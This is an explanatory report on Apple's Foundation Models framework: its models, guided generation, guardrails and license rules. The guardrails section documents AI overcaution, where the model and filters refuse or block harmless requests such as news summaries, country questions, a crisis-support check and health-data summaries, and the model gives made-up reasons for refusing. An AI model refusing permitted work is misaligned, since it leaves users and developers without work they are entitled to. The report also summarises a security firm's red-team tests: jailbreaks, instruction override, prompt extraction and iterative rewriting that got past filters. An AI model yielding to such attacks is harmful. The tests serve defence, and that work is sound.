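# Apple's Foundation Models Framework and Its Acceptable-Use Requirements

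## What is the Foundation Models framework, and what can an app do with it?

Apple's Foundation Models framework is a programming interface that lets an app send text to a large language model and use the reply. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it summarise or rewrite text and answer questions. Developers call the framework from Swift, Apple's programming language. During its first year, the framework gave access only to the model that runs on the user's own iPhone, iPad or Mac as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features of its operating systems. In June 2026, Apple extended the interface to its larger server models and to models from other companies.

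Apple announced the framework at its developer conference on 9 June 2025 (MacRumors, *Apple Announces Foundation Models Framework for Developers to Leverage AI*, 2025) and released it that September with iOS 26, iPadOS 26 and macOS 26. Apple Intelligence dates from 2024, but until the framework arrived, its language models served Apple's own features, such as rewriting text and summarising notifications, and outside apps could not send them prompts. Developers could rent a model from a company such as OpenAI, but they had to pay for every request and rely on a stable internet connection (*A Developer's Guide to Apple's Foundation Models Framework in iOS 26*).

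The first apps mostly used the model for small jobs. In a press release of 29 September, Apple (2025) described a journaling app, Stoic, that suggests writing prompts based on the user's recent entries, and a to-do app, Stuff, that turns the typed words "Call Sophia Friday" into a dated task.

### The on-device model of 2025

The model behind these features has about 3 billion weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers adjusted in training that determine what it writes. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up about 6 gigabytes, most of a phone's working memory. Apple cut them to 2 bits each, so they take up less than 1 gigabyte. Two bits can encode only four values, so every weight becomes −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5 times a scale factor. Apple says in its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), that it simulated this rounding during training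 so that the model could adjust to it.

Memory also limits how much text the model can handle at once. Models read and write in tokens, or short pieces of text. In a technical note for developers, Apple says a token is three to four characters of English, or about one character of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The context window, the most a model can process at one time, was 4,096 tokens per session, or roughly 12,000 to 16,000 characters of English. The developer's instructions, the user's text and the model's answers all have to fit inside it.

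At release, Apple Intelligence supported English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, simplified Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The framework runs on any device that supports Apple Intelligence and has it turned on. Apple Intelligence usually requires 8 gigabytes of memory, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026), and the iPhone 15 Pro meets this requirement.

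Apple recommends the model for summarising, picking out names and dates, refining text, short dialogues and creative writing. It warns in the technical report that the model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) points out that Apple's developer guide also lists basic mathematics, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid". An app therefore works best when it supplies the facts and uses the model only for the wording.

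### Apple's own comparison with similar models

Apple compared the 2025 model with open models of similar size, whose weights anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. It used three standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, MMMLU is its multilingual counterpart, and MGSM has grade-school math problems in several languages. Apple used versions of the rival models that answer without reasoning at length first, and tested them only in languages its own models support. The scores are percentages of correct answers, rounded here to one decimal place and ordered by MMLU score.

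| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 75.1 | 66.5 | 83.0 |
| Apple on-device | 67.9 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 56.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 57.8 | 50.9 | 77.8 |

Apple's model comes second on the first two tests, well behind Qwen-3-4B, and third on the last. (Apple writes that it also beats Gemma-3n-E4B on MGSM, but its own table has Gemma ahead by almost three points.)

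The table probably overstates the performance of the model that people have on their phones. Elsewhere in the report, Apple gives an MMLU score of 67.8 for the 16-bit model and 64.4 for the compressed one, so the score in the table (67.85 before rounding) appears to belong to the uncompressed version. With a score of 64.4, Apple's model would fall below Qwen-2.5-3B. Compression also lowered its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 85.1 to 82.3. In a web post that accompanied the models, Apple (2025) instead reported a 1.5% improvement on MMLU after compression and a loss of about 4.6% on MGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the report's figures.

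Apple also had people compare answers side by side on tasks including summarising, brainstorming and coding. Outside the United States, graders also judged whether an answer sounded native. For example, an answer to a British user's question about sport should say "football", not "soccer". Apple reports that its model did well against Qwen-2.5-3B and was competitive in English with the larger Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Some of these comparisons used the compressed model, and those are better evidence than the table of what an app will get. Together, the results put Apple's model roughly level with open models of its size in mid-2025.

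### From a user's notes to a quiz

Personalised quizzes were among the first uses Apple advertised, and they illustrate most of what the framework does. Suppose a student has typed notes on cell biology and taps a button marked "Quiz me".

The app first checks whether the model is available. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation page lists the possible results: the model is available, the device is not eligible, the model is not ready (it may still be downloading), or the model is unavailable for some other reason. If the model is unavailable, the app needs something else to show, perhaps a set of ready-made questions.

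If the model is available, the app opens a session, an object that holds the record of the exchange. The app can add to this record but, for the sake of speed, cannot rewrite what is already there. The model caches intermediate results for each token it processes. Because the earlier text never changes, those results stay valid, and the model has to process only the new text.

The developer then gives the session its instructions, which come before any user input and apply throughout the session. For the quiz app, they might tell the model to write multiple-choice questions for a student using only facts from the notes. The prompt follows, with the notes and a request for five questions. Long notes may not fit in the context window. InfoQ (2026) reported that since iOS 26.4 an app can read the window's size and count the tokens in a text before sending it, so the quiz app can split a long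 document across several sessions. Apple's guardrails, which filter harmful content, check both the prompt and the answer.

A plain-text reply would be awkward at this point, because the app needs to know which words are the question and which answer is right. The developer therefore defines the form of the answer in Swift:

```swift
@Generable
struct Question {
    let text: String
    @Guide(.count(4)) let answers: [String]
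    @Guide(.range(0...3)) let correct: Int
}
```

This is called guided generation. The `@Generable` mark makes the Swift compiler translate the definition into a standard description of the format, which the framework adds to the prompt. Apple trained the model on examples of such descriptions, so it tends to follow them, and constrained decoding guarantees that it does. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every one of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The operating system rules out the tokens that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. When it reaches the field `correct`, only the digits 0 to 3 remain. The framework then converts the finished text into Swift values, which the app can use to draw its buttons. The framework also delivers partly finished answers, so the app can display the questions as they arrive.

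Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of an answer. The model can still mark the wrong option as correct, and the app will accept it because that option's number also fits the required format.

Tool calling helps with the content. A tool is a function in the app, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The quiz app could offer one that searches the student's older notes. If the model needs a definition that isn't on the current page, it writes a request to the search tool that includes a search term. The framework runs the function and adds the result to the session, and the model continues with that result available. Constrained decoding also applies to these requests, so the model cannot invent a tool or leave out an input. CellWalk, a biology app, uses tool calling to base its explanations of scientific terms on the app's own data.

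### Adapters, and their end

Apple offered adapters for apps that need a skill prompting can't teach, such as writing questions in the exact style of one medical board. An adapter leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has only 32 columns and *A* has only 32 rows. For a *W* of 2,000 by 2,000, the developer trains 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Apple also uses this technique itself to recover some of the quality lost to compression.

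Adapters were always a burden to maintain because each one worked with only one version of Apple's model. The developer had to train a new adapter whenever Apple changed the model, and the app had to download the one that matched the user's device. In the June 2026 developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, an Apple employee told a company that used adapters in its apps, "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." According to Apple's download page, *Foundation Models adapter training*, the last version of the training software does not work with the 2027 systems. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple's staff pointed developers to Core AI, a separate framework, for more customisation. Simon found that Apple still ships adapters for its own use, and suspects that outside developers' adapters would have broken with every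 update.

### The models of 2026

Apple replaced the on-device model in iOS 27 and its related operating systems. Apple describes its third generation of models as a set of five, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", with two for devices and three for servers. Of the two device models, AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, like its predecessor, and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

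The larger model would not fit into a phone's working memory in the usual way, so Apple keeps it in flash storage, which has far more room. Reading new weights from flash for every token would be too slow. A small part of the model therefore selects the groups of weights that suit the prompt, loads them into memory beside a core that is always active, and updates the selection from time to time as the answer grows. In Simon's tests on a MacBook Pro in October 2026, Apple's model and its safety models together used 2.0 gibibytes of memory shortly after a long request, compared with about 15 for a conventional open model of the same class. On 20 mathematics problems, Apple's model used about a third of the energy of the best open build in the test, but it finished last of four in mathematics.

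It is less clear how much of this is Google's work. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none", and MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) took this to cover the Gemini models that Google itself deploys. That does not rule out other kinds of help from Google. The only trace Simon could measure from outside is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, which has the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3.

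According to Apple's June 2026 list, Core Advanced runs only on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, iPads with an M4 chip or later, Macs with an M3 or later, and the Vision Pro with an M5. The iPads and Macs also need at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The standard iPhone 17, with 8 gigabytes, does not qualify. In the forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee confirmed that all other supported devices get AFM 3 Core and told developers to "Plan to have different models." The same app can therefore produce a better quiz on one phone than on another with the same software. Answers may also change on a single phone after an update, and Apple advises developers in its list of framework changes to retest their prompts on the new model.

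Apple compares the new generation with its 2025 models, not with rivals. Its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of text prompts and the old model on 23.3%, and nearly a third were ties.

The size of the new context window is uncertain. Sample code for Apple's conference session *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows 8,192 tokens on the device, twice the old limit. But a participant in the thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* reported a figure of 4,096 from Apple's question-and-answer labs at the same conference. Apple's presenters told developers to read the size from the device and adapt to the hardware, so it may well vary.

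### Images, servers and other companies' models

The 2026 framework also accepts images. The student could photograph a page of handwriting, and the app would attach the photo to the prompt along with the request for questions. Larger images use more tokens and take longer to process. Apple also supplies tools that extract text from images, read barcodes, and search content on the device through Spotlight, Apple's search system.

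For harder tasks, an app can use a larger Apple model that runs on Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple designed so that the company cannot keep or read users' data. The model has a context window of 32,000 tokens and can reason at length before answering, with the amount of reasoning set by the developer. It also makes the framework available on Apple Watch. Smaller developers can use the model for free.

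The most far-reaching change is a common interface called `LanguageModel`. Any company can write a Swift package that connects its model to this interface, and sessions, tools and guided generation then work much as they do with Apple's own models. Anthropic released a package for its Claude models on 8 June 2026 (*Building intelligent apps for Apple platforms with Claude*, 2026), and Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page now names Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. The developer usually has to arrange access with the provider and pay by the token. Open models that run on the device can also use the interface. Outside programmers have adopted it too. *AnyLanguageModel 1.0* (Mattt, 2026) presents a free package that works with any model that supports the interface.

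One session can combine several models. With dynamic profiles, also added in 2026, the developer defines sets of instructions, tools and model settings that the app switches between during a conversation. The quiz app might write its questions on the phone and send a student's essay answer to the server model for comment.

Apple also promised to publish the framework's source code so that the same Swift code could run on Linux servers. In June 2026, it said the release would come "Later this summer", according to *Apple Is Open-Sourcing the Foundation Models Framework*. A companion package, Apple's *Foundation Models framework utilities*, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub that same week and supports Linux distributions such as Ubuntu. No reliable report of the core framework's release had emerged by early December 2026, though that does not rule one out.

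## How do the built-in guardrails work, and what do they block by mistake?

Apple's guardrails filter prompts and answers. They work separately from the language model and are on by default. Apple built them to stop apps from generating harmful content, but they also block some harmless text. Developers reported many of these false positives during the test period in summer 2025, and new cases appeared in 2026.

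### One request through the filters

Suppose the student from the quiz example now asks for five questions on a page of notes about the First World War. The app sends its instructions and a prompt containing the notes, and the guardrails check both before the model starts work. They also treat tool calls as input, according to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a conference session for developers.

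If the guardrails flag the input, the framework throws a guardrail violation error, which the app's code has to catch, and the student gets no quiz. Otherwise the model writes its questions, and the guardrails check those too. This second check can stop a harmful answer even when someone has worded the prompt to get past the first.

*llm.codes vs Apple Documentation*, by the programmer dive (2025), includes a saved copy of Apple's June 2025 documentation, which gives self-harm, violence and adult sexual material as examples of what the guardrails flag. Notes on a war mention violence, so whether the quiz is blocked depends on how strict the filters are. Extreme cases are easy to classify. In *A First Look* (2025), a safety test by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, "How to make a bomb?" produced a guardrail violation and "How to make tea?" produced an answer.

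The error contains little information. In examples developers have posted, the description is usually just "May contain sensitive or unsafe content", with no mention of a word or subject, so the app can't tell the student what to change. Apple suggests that the app say it can't process the request and perhaps offer alternatives. If the student didn't ask for anything, for example because the app was preparing a suggestion in the background, Apple says the app can ignore the error.

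Apple says in its 2025 web post that it trained "guardrail models" on data for each language. Error logs in the developer forum thread *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors* list two components, `instruct_300m.safety` and `safety_embedding_deny.all`. Judging only from the names, the first may be a small language model with 300 million parameters that classifies text, and the second may be a list of forbidden content that the system compares with the text by meaning.

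### When the model itself refuses

Apple also trained the language model to be careful with sensitive topics. The model can decline a request that the filters let through. An app needs to handle these refusals differently from guardrail violations.

When an app uses guided generation, it receives a refusal as a distinct error. With plain text, the model returns the refusal as an ordinary response, such as "I cannot assist with that request", which the app can mistakenly display as the summary the user asked for. In the thread *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, an Apple engineer confirmed that apps can catch refusals only when they use guided generation, and said that code will not always be able to tell a plain-text refusal from an answer.

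The developer who started that thread was building a news app and had told the model to give a reason whenever it failed. The model described one article as "biased and opinionated", although the developer had asked for a neutral summary. It rejected another because of "unsafe content" about a politician's possible influence over the Federal Reserve board. The engineer warned against treating these explanations as accurate error messages, because the model generates them the same way as any other text.

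### A looser setting for text the user supplies

News apps and journals often handle upsetting material for good reasons, and summarising a crime report doesn't make it more dangerous. In the fifth beta of iOS 26, Apple added a setting called permissive content transformations for apps that summarise, rephrase or otherwise rework existing text. With this setting, sensitive content in the supplied text no longer triggers a guardrail violation.

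An Apple engineer described this setting in the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* as a way to turn the guardrails off. That is roughly right for the filters, but the model can still refuse. The setting applies only to plain text, so the normal filters return if the app asks for guided generation.

The second limit matters because guided generation is one of the framework's main attractions. A developer with sensitive material has to choose between looser filters and an answer in a reliable format. The news app's developer found that some articles failed with the looser setting but worked with guided generation and the normal filters. Since the developer could not know in advance which would work, the app had to process much of its content twice.

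### The layers Apple asks developers to add

Apple presents the guardrails as the lowest of several layers. In its 2025 session, it compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The developer has to supply the other layers, and Apple's license agreement also requires "reasonable guardrails".

**Instructions.** Apple trained the model to follow the developer's instructions over anything in a prompt, so the instructions are a good place for safety rules. For a diary app, Apple added a line telling the model to respond to negative entries in an empathetic and wholesome way. Putting a user's words or text from a web page into the instructions is dangerous, because the model would follow them as if the developer had written them.

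Apple says that instructions are "not bulletproof". CyCraft tested them by placing a safety rule in the instructions and trying to override it with 196 different attacks in the prompt. Apple's model and guardrails together resisted 70.4% of the attacks. When CyCraft rewrote the rules with important words in capital letters, as Apple recommends, the figure rose to 76.0%. The difference is about 11 attacks, so chance may account for some of it.

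Passing whatever the user types straight to the model is the riskiest design. Placing the user's words inside a prompt written by the developer is safer, and offering a fixed list of prompts is safest. The developer can also restrict the answer. In one of Apple's examples, the user can type any request for breakfast, but guided generation limits the reply to waffles, pancakes, bagels or eggs.

Some apps need their own safety measures because general filters can't cover every harm. A bagel recipe may contain nuts, for example, which a filter for violence or sex wouldn't catch, so Apple suggests an allergy warning or a setting for dietary restrictions. A trivia app might need a list of blocked words or, if the developer has the expertise, a separately trained classifier. The developer can include the list in the app's code or have the app download it from a server, which allows changes to the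 list without an app update.

To find these risks, Apple asks developers to go through each AI feature, list what could go wrong, and rate the harm. In its example of a game set in a coffee shop, Apple rates free conversation with the characters "critical" because a character might say something harmful. An insulting review of the player's coffee is "moderate", and ordering from a fixed menu has no identified risk.

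Developers should test their app with a set of ordinary prompts and prompts likely to cause trouble, then check the answers by hand or with a larger language model. They should repeat the tests regularly because Apple may change the guardrails at any time, even without an operating system update, so a prompt that works today could fail next week.

Tools need extra care because they let the model take actions as well as write text. In 2026, Apple added a way for the app to inspect each tool call and stop it before it runs, according to *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*. Another addition lets the app edit the conversation record before the model reads it, for instance to remove personal data or mark text from outside sources.

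### Tests of how well the guardrails stop attacks

Apple describes its safety evaluation in the web post that accompanied the 2025 models. It tested the models on summarising, answering questions and brainstorming with high-risk and sensitive content. Automatic systems and people inside and outside the company graded the answers, and Apple compared its models with those of other companies. It also tested each of its features separately before release. For other languages, it machine-translated test prompts, generated new ones and had native speakers refine them, while human testers looked for risks specific to each region. The post gives no results, so it offers little evidence of how much harmful text gets through or how much harmless text the filters block.

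CyCraft did publish numbers from tests it ran in June 2025 on a MacBook Pro with the first beta of macOS 26. It used 2,280 jailbreaks (attempts to get content the model should refuse), the 196 attacks on instructions mentioned above, and 300 attempts to make the model reveal its instructions. The table compares Apple's results with those of a small OpenAI model and a small Meta model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

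| Model | Jailbreaks | Overriding instructions | Revealing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device | 99.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 95.7 | 69.5 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.9 | 55.1 | 44.1 |

The jailbreak score is high, but CyCraft gave full marks for every guardrail violation, so a filter that blocked all text would have scored 100. This result is compatible with developers' complaints that the guardrails block too much.

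In another test, CyCraft started with 50 harmful requests and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite each one based on the answers from Apple's model. Most attempts failed, but a manual review found that 13 of the 50 had produced technical detail that might help an attacker, and five more were borderline. The guardrails evidently block openly harmful requests more reliably than disguised ones.

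### Harmless text blocked in the 2025 test versions

Complaints rose sharply with the third test version of iOS 26, in July 2025. In the thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, one developer wrote that every request now failed, compared with about 10% before. Another developer reported that Apple's sample trip-planning app failed each time it tried to write an itinerary. The guardrails also rejected a blog post recommending a folding phone stand, and a sentence from an article about *Murderbot*, a science fiction series on Apple's streaming service. The sentence described a program that wants nothing to do with humans.

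In the same thread, a developer reported errors for "What is the phone number for emergency services in the US?" Another developer tried six questions about Sweden and the same six about New York, including population and whether the people are friendly. The guardrails blocked all six about Sweden and only one about New York.

Country names seem to have been part of the problem. A participant in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* couldn't get the capital of France or several other real countries, but the model answered when asked about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. This developer suspected a filter against political topics. The trip planner fits the pattern, since one developer got it working by deleting a line with an example trip to Japan. The questions about capitals worked again in the fourth test version.

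Other mistakes may come from single words or parts of words. In *FoundationModels Content Sanitizer Blocking Legitimate Text Processing*, a developer reported that the filter flagged an audio file's name, apparently because the file was recorded with a microphone called the SEX1S. But many blocks had no obvious trigger. A developer working on a camping assistant got errors on more than half of all prompts, including some about purifying water and where to put a tent. For other developers, the same prompt passed on one attempt and failed on the next.

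Apple first advised developers to rephrase the prompt without potentially sensitive words, add detail if it was short, and file a report if the content was harmless. This is of little use to a news app, which cannot change the wording of the news it handles. Later an Apple engineer apologised "for all the headaches", said the company was working to reduce false positives, and recommended the looser setting for summaries. The engineer also asked developers to include their language and region in reports, because these influence the guardrails. A prompt that works for a developer in one country may therefore fail for a user in another. The developer of the news app wrote in August that about a dozen reports filed since June had received no visible response.

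### Missing files that looked like unsafe content

Some guardrail violations were not caused by the text. One beginner asked the model to extract the time from "Go to gym at 7PM" and received a warning about unsafe content. The error details showed that the device was missing one of the safety files. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, Apple's staff called this a bug and suggested opening the Apple Intelligence settings while on Wi-Fi, which should start the download.

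*guardrail error xcode 26* (2025), a blog post from August, describes a similar error on a system whose language setting Apple Intelligence apparently did not support, although the framework reported the model as available. After the release, a developer on macOS 26.2 also had trouble with the missing files, but found that the same apps worked on an iPhone. Apple later advised keeping the Mac and its development software on exactly the same version, and turning Apple Intelligence off, restarting, and turning it back on.

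The framework should block a request when it can't load the safety model, since otherwise unchecked text would get through. But it mistakenly reported the fault as unsafe content, which sent developers looking for bad words in their prompts. Some complaints about strict filters in summer 2025 may therefore have been about broken installations. The errors posted for the trip planner and the phone stand list no missing files, however, so the filters probably did classify that text as unsafe.

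### False positives since the release

The developer's handbook *Safety and Best Practices* reports that the guardrails had become somewhat less strict by the time iOS 26 came out, but that difficult subjects still caused problems. Its author worked on an app in which people write about grief and trauma. At first, the guardrails let through only about 60% of the app's prompts. After many revisions and a switch to the looser setting, they let through nearly all of them.

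A more troubling case involved one sec, an app that helps people spend less time on social media. After iOS 26 came out, the app added a conversation in which users explain why they want to open a social media app. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, so the app uses the model to check whether the person seems to be in deep distress and, if so, shows a banner with crisis support details. The developer reported in *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* that the guardrails often blocked this check, so the app couldn't determine whether to show the banner.

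The filters may well have correctly flagged these conversations as sensitive, but they blocked a request meant to help the user just as they would block a harmful one. The looser setting doesn't help, because the app uses guided generation to get its answer. The developer asked for more specific errors, which might at least let an app distinguish a conversation about self-harm from one about something else. Apple replied that its team was investigating.

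Updates have also broken working apps. Around the release of iOS 26.5, users of one App Store app began to complain, and its developer found that requests that had succeeded a few weeks earlier now caused guardrail violations (*Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*). Apple's list of model versions shows new models for 26.4 and 27.0 but none specifically for 26.5, so a change to the filters is a more likely explanation than a change to the model. In the thread, Apple's staff again recommended filing a report with the instructions, prompt and tools attached.

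In test versions of iOS 27, the name of a leading player, Judd Trump, triggered the guardrails in a snooker app. Its developer explained in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the prompt "Tell me about Judd Trump" failed under the normal filters. The looser setting solved the problem for plain text but not for guided generation, which the app needed to choose between player cards, match cards and tables.

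A health app had summarised users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data since early 2026, but every request failed on the second test version of iOS 27. Its developer reported in the thread *Foundation Models* that the text passed the filters but the new model itself refused, so the looser setting didn't help. The developer of a journaling app replied with a similar experience. Both apps still worked on iOS 26.

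The forum reports show false positives in many kinds of app, but none gives a reliable error rate. The percentages come from individual apps with their own kinds of text, and people are more likely to post when something fails. CyCraft's benchmarks consisted of attacks, so they don't measure how often the guardrails block harmless prompts either.

Apple's larger server model may also block harmless requests. A participant in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* reported frequent guardrail violations on iOS 27 when asking the Private Cloud Compute model to analyse harmless songs. Identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and the developer sent Apple eight examples.

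## What does Apple forbid developers to do with the models?

Apple lists the forbidden uses on a web page called "Acceptable use requirements for the Foundation Models framework". The Apple Developer Program License Agreement, the contract developers accept to distribute apps, makes that list binding. The text of the list was not available, so this report relies on the license agreement and Apple's other published rules. It cannot confirm whether the list covers violence, sexual content, self-harm, fraud, regulated services such as medicine and law, the extraction of training data, or attempts to get around the safeguards.

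Other companies' lists give a rough idea of what such rules contain. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, cites Meta's policy for its open model Llama 2. That policy prohibits using the model for crimes such as terrorism and human trafficking, harmful content such as defamation and encouragement of self-harm, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Apple's list may be narrower or broader.

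Apple's rules are also separate from its guardrails. The guardrails block some harmless prompts, and a prompt that passes them may still serve a forbidden purpose, so a developer can't find out what the contract allows by trying prompts.

### How the license agreement binds developers

In the version in force in August 2026, Apple covers the framework in one sentence, which requires anyone who uses it to follow the acceptable use requirements and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support them. These duties start with "accessing, prompting, or otherwise using" the framework, so they apply even to a prototype that never reaches the App Store.

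Developers must maintain guardrails, which makes them partly responsible for what their users do. Suppose a writing app sends whatever the user types straight to the model. Its developer may mean no harm, but would find it hard to argue that the app has reasonable guardrails if users can easily make it produce forbidden content.

The clause doesn't define "reasonable". Apple's safety advice to developers is probably the best guide to what the company would accept. Relying on the built-in filters alone looks risky, since the clause gives the duty to the developer. Apple's *Foundation Models SDK for Python Documentation* tells programmers that "it's your responsibility to design AI experiences with care". Developers whose apps switch to the looser setting for sensitive text have to do more of this work themselves.

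The rules can change after an app is released. The agreement incorporates the list "as may be updated from time-to-time", and Apple may change the agreement's terms at any time. New program requirements don't apply retroactively to apps already in the App Store, but this offers little protection in practice because Apple reserves the right to remove apps that don't comply with them. Developers who reject new terms lose access to Apple's software, certificates and services.

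Apple's Enterprise Program agreement, which covers apps that companies make for their own staff, also refers to the acceptable use requirements (Apple, 2025). Programmers who use the Python kit must accept the agreement for Xcode, Apple's development software.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The earlier clause, which Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces in full, imposed the same two duties and also required developers to keep their adapters compatible with the current release of the model. Apple warned that the app might otherwise become incompatible with the current operating system.

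Developers could not use adapters to get around the list of forbidden uses either. In the October 2025 agreement, Apple (2025) defined an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model "for a purpose permitted by" the acceptable use requirements. A developer who trained an adapter for a forbidden purpose would therefore have had no right under the agreement to use it.

Apple revised the agreement on 8 June 2026, the day it opened the framework to other companies' models. AppleMagazine reports that the revision grouped the AI terms together, updated the requirements for the framework and changed the terms on access to Apple's models. The table shows the framework clause before and after the revision.

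| | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "the model" accessed by the framework | "a model" accessed by the framework |
| Follow the acceptable use requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain reasonable guardrails | Yes | Yes |
| Keep adapters compatible | Yes | Not in the clause |

The adapter duty had become impossible to meet on the new systems, because Apple's training software doesn't work with them.

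The new AI section also covers SiriKit and App Intents, two interfaces that connect apps to Siri and other system features. Apple's terms for these are much more detailed. For example, an app may not use information from either one to serve advertising, and may send it off the device only for limited purposes, such as carrying out the user's request. The Foundation Models clause contains no such limits, so any restriction on what an app may do with the model's answers must come from the acceptable use requirements or another part of the agreement.

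### Does the list apply to another company's model?

It very probably does when the app calls that model through the framework. The change from "the model" to "a model" fits Apple's new description of the framework's role as "integrating any large language model into your app". Even the old wording might have been enough, since it covered any use of the framework itself.

Suppose a study app uses the framework to send a student's essay to Anthropic's Claude. The developer has to follow Apple's requirements even though the app isn't using Apple's model. If the app sent the essay to Anthropic without using the framework, this clause would not apply, but App Review's other rules would. According to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*, one of those rules requires disclosure when an app shares personal data with third-party AI.

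A developer who uses Claude must also follow Anthropic's terms. Anthropic bills Claude requests to the developer's own Anthropic account. The app chooses which model to use for each session, so an app that switches between Claude and Apple's model must meet both companies' terms. The main open question is whether Apple's list makes exceptions for models Apple doesn't supply.

### Two medical apps

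The framework clause doesn't mention health, so whether the contract allows a health app depends mainly on the acceptable use requirements. This applies both to an app that summarises notes a user has received from a doctor and to one that asks about symptoms and names a likely illness.

The summary app is easier to justify. Apple recommends the model for summarising, and in its September 2025 press release it praised apps that deliver "insightful summaries of workout metrics". Medical notes are more sensitive than workouts, because a summary that leaves out an allergy or changes a dose could hurt someone. Reasonable guardrails might include showing the original notes beside the summary and telling the user to rely on the notes.

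The diagnosis app is more doubtful. If Apple's list forbids regulated healthcare, or forbids unqualified medical advice as Meta's policy does, the app would probably break it. Apple has also warned developers not to treat the on-device model as a source of general knowledge, and a diagnosis needs medical knowledge that isn't in the user's description of the symptoms.

An app that summarizes a doctor's notes can end up giving a diagnosis during a conversation. If the summary says "Your notes record high blood sugar," the user may well ask what that means, and the model may answer "You may have diabetes," which is a diagnosis if the doctor never wrote it. The developer could reduce this risk by not allowing follow-up questions, or by using guided generation to limit the answer to fields such as medicines and appointment dates. The app would still need to check the contents of those fields against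 the notes.

Legal apps raise a similar problem. Cult of Mac lists Signeasy among the apps that adopted the framework, which it uses to summarise documents and answer questions about contracts. This suggests that Apple accepts at least some questions about legal documents, but it doesn't show that an app may tell a user whether to sign one.

Apple's rules on medical devices apply separately. According to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026), developers of medical, health and fitness apps in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the United States must declare whether the app is a regulated medical device. The rule also covers apps in other categories that often refer to medical treatment. New apps have had to do this since March 2026, and existing apps have until early 2027, after which Apple will refuse updates from developers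 who haven't declared. Both of the apps above would need to declare their status, but that would not settle whether they may use Apple's model, because Apple's contract could still forbid a diagnosis app that a regulator had approved.

### How Apple can enforce the rules

Apple's main chance to stop a forbidden use is its review of apps before release. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025), experts review every app in the App Store. When developers submit an app, they guarantee that it meets Apple's requirements, promise not to hide features from the reviewers and agree to answer questions. Most updates also go through review. Test versions for people outside the developer's organisation need a review too, though Apple may not review later test versions if the changes are small.

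The reviewers also apply the general content rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which forbid realistic portrayals of people being killed or tortured, depictions that encourage illegal or reckless use of weapons, and pornography. An app that used the model to write pornography would break these rules regardless of the acceptable use requirements. Apple tightened the guidelines again on 16 October 2026. Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* that the changes target "nudification" apps, which use AI to make nude images of people from ordinary photos, and apps that deceive reviewers about what they do.

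An AI feature is hard to review even when the developer is honest. A reviewer can try only a few prompts, and the answers may change when Apple updates the model. An app can also load the model's instructions from a server, so the developer can change how the feature behaves without submitting an update. Hiding a feature from reviewers this way would break the agreement, but Apple could enforce the agreement only if it noticed the violation.

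After release, Apple can remove an app from the App Store. It can also revoke the developer's certificates, the digital signatures that Apple's systems use to check where an app came from. Apple may do this "at any time, in its sole discretion", including when the developer breaches any term of the agreement. A Mac app may stop running when Apple revokes its certificate, even if the developer distributed it outside the App Store. Apple may also warn the app's users if it thinks this is necessary for their safety, privacy or security.

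These powers matter most for Mac apps distributed outside the App Store, because Apple checks those apps less thoroughly before release. Developers can send them to Apple for notarization, a mostly automatic scan for malware and security flaws. Apple sometimes investigates manually as well, but only for security. A Mac app could therefore pass notarization and reach its users before anyone at Apple had looked at how it uses the model.

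It is unclear whether Apple has ever rejected or removed an app specifically for breaking the acceptable use requirements. The developer complaints described earlier are about blocked prompts and refusals, not App Review.

### What Apple can see

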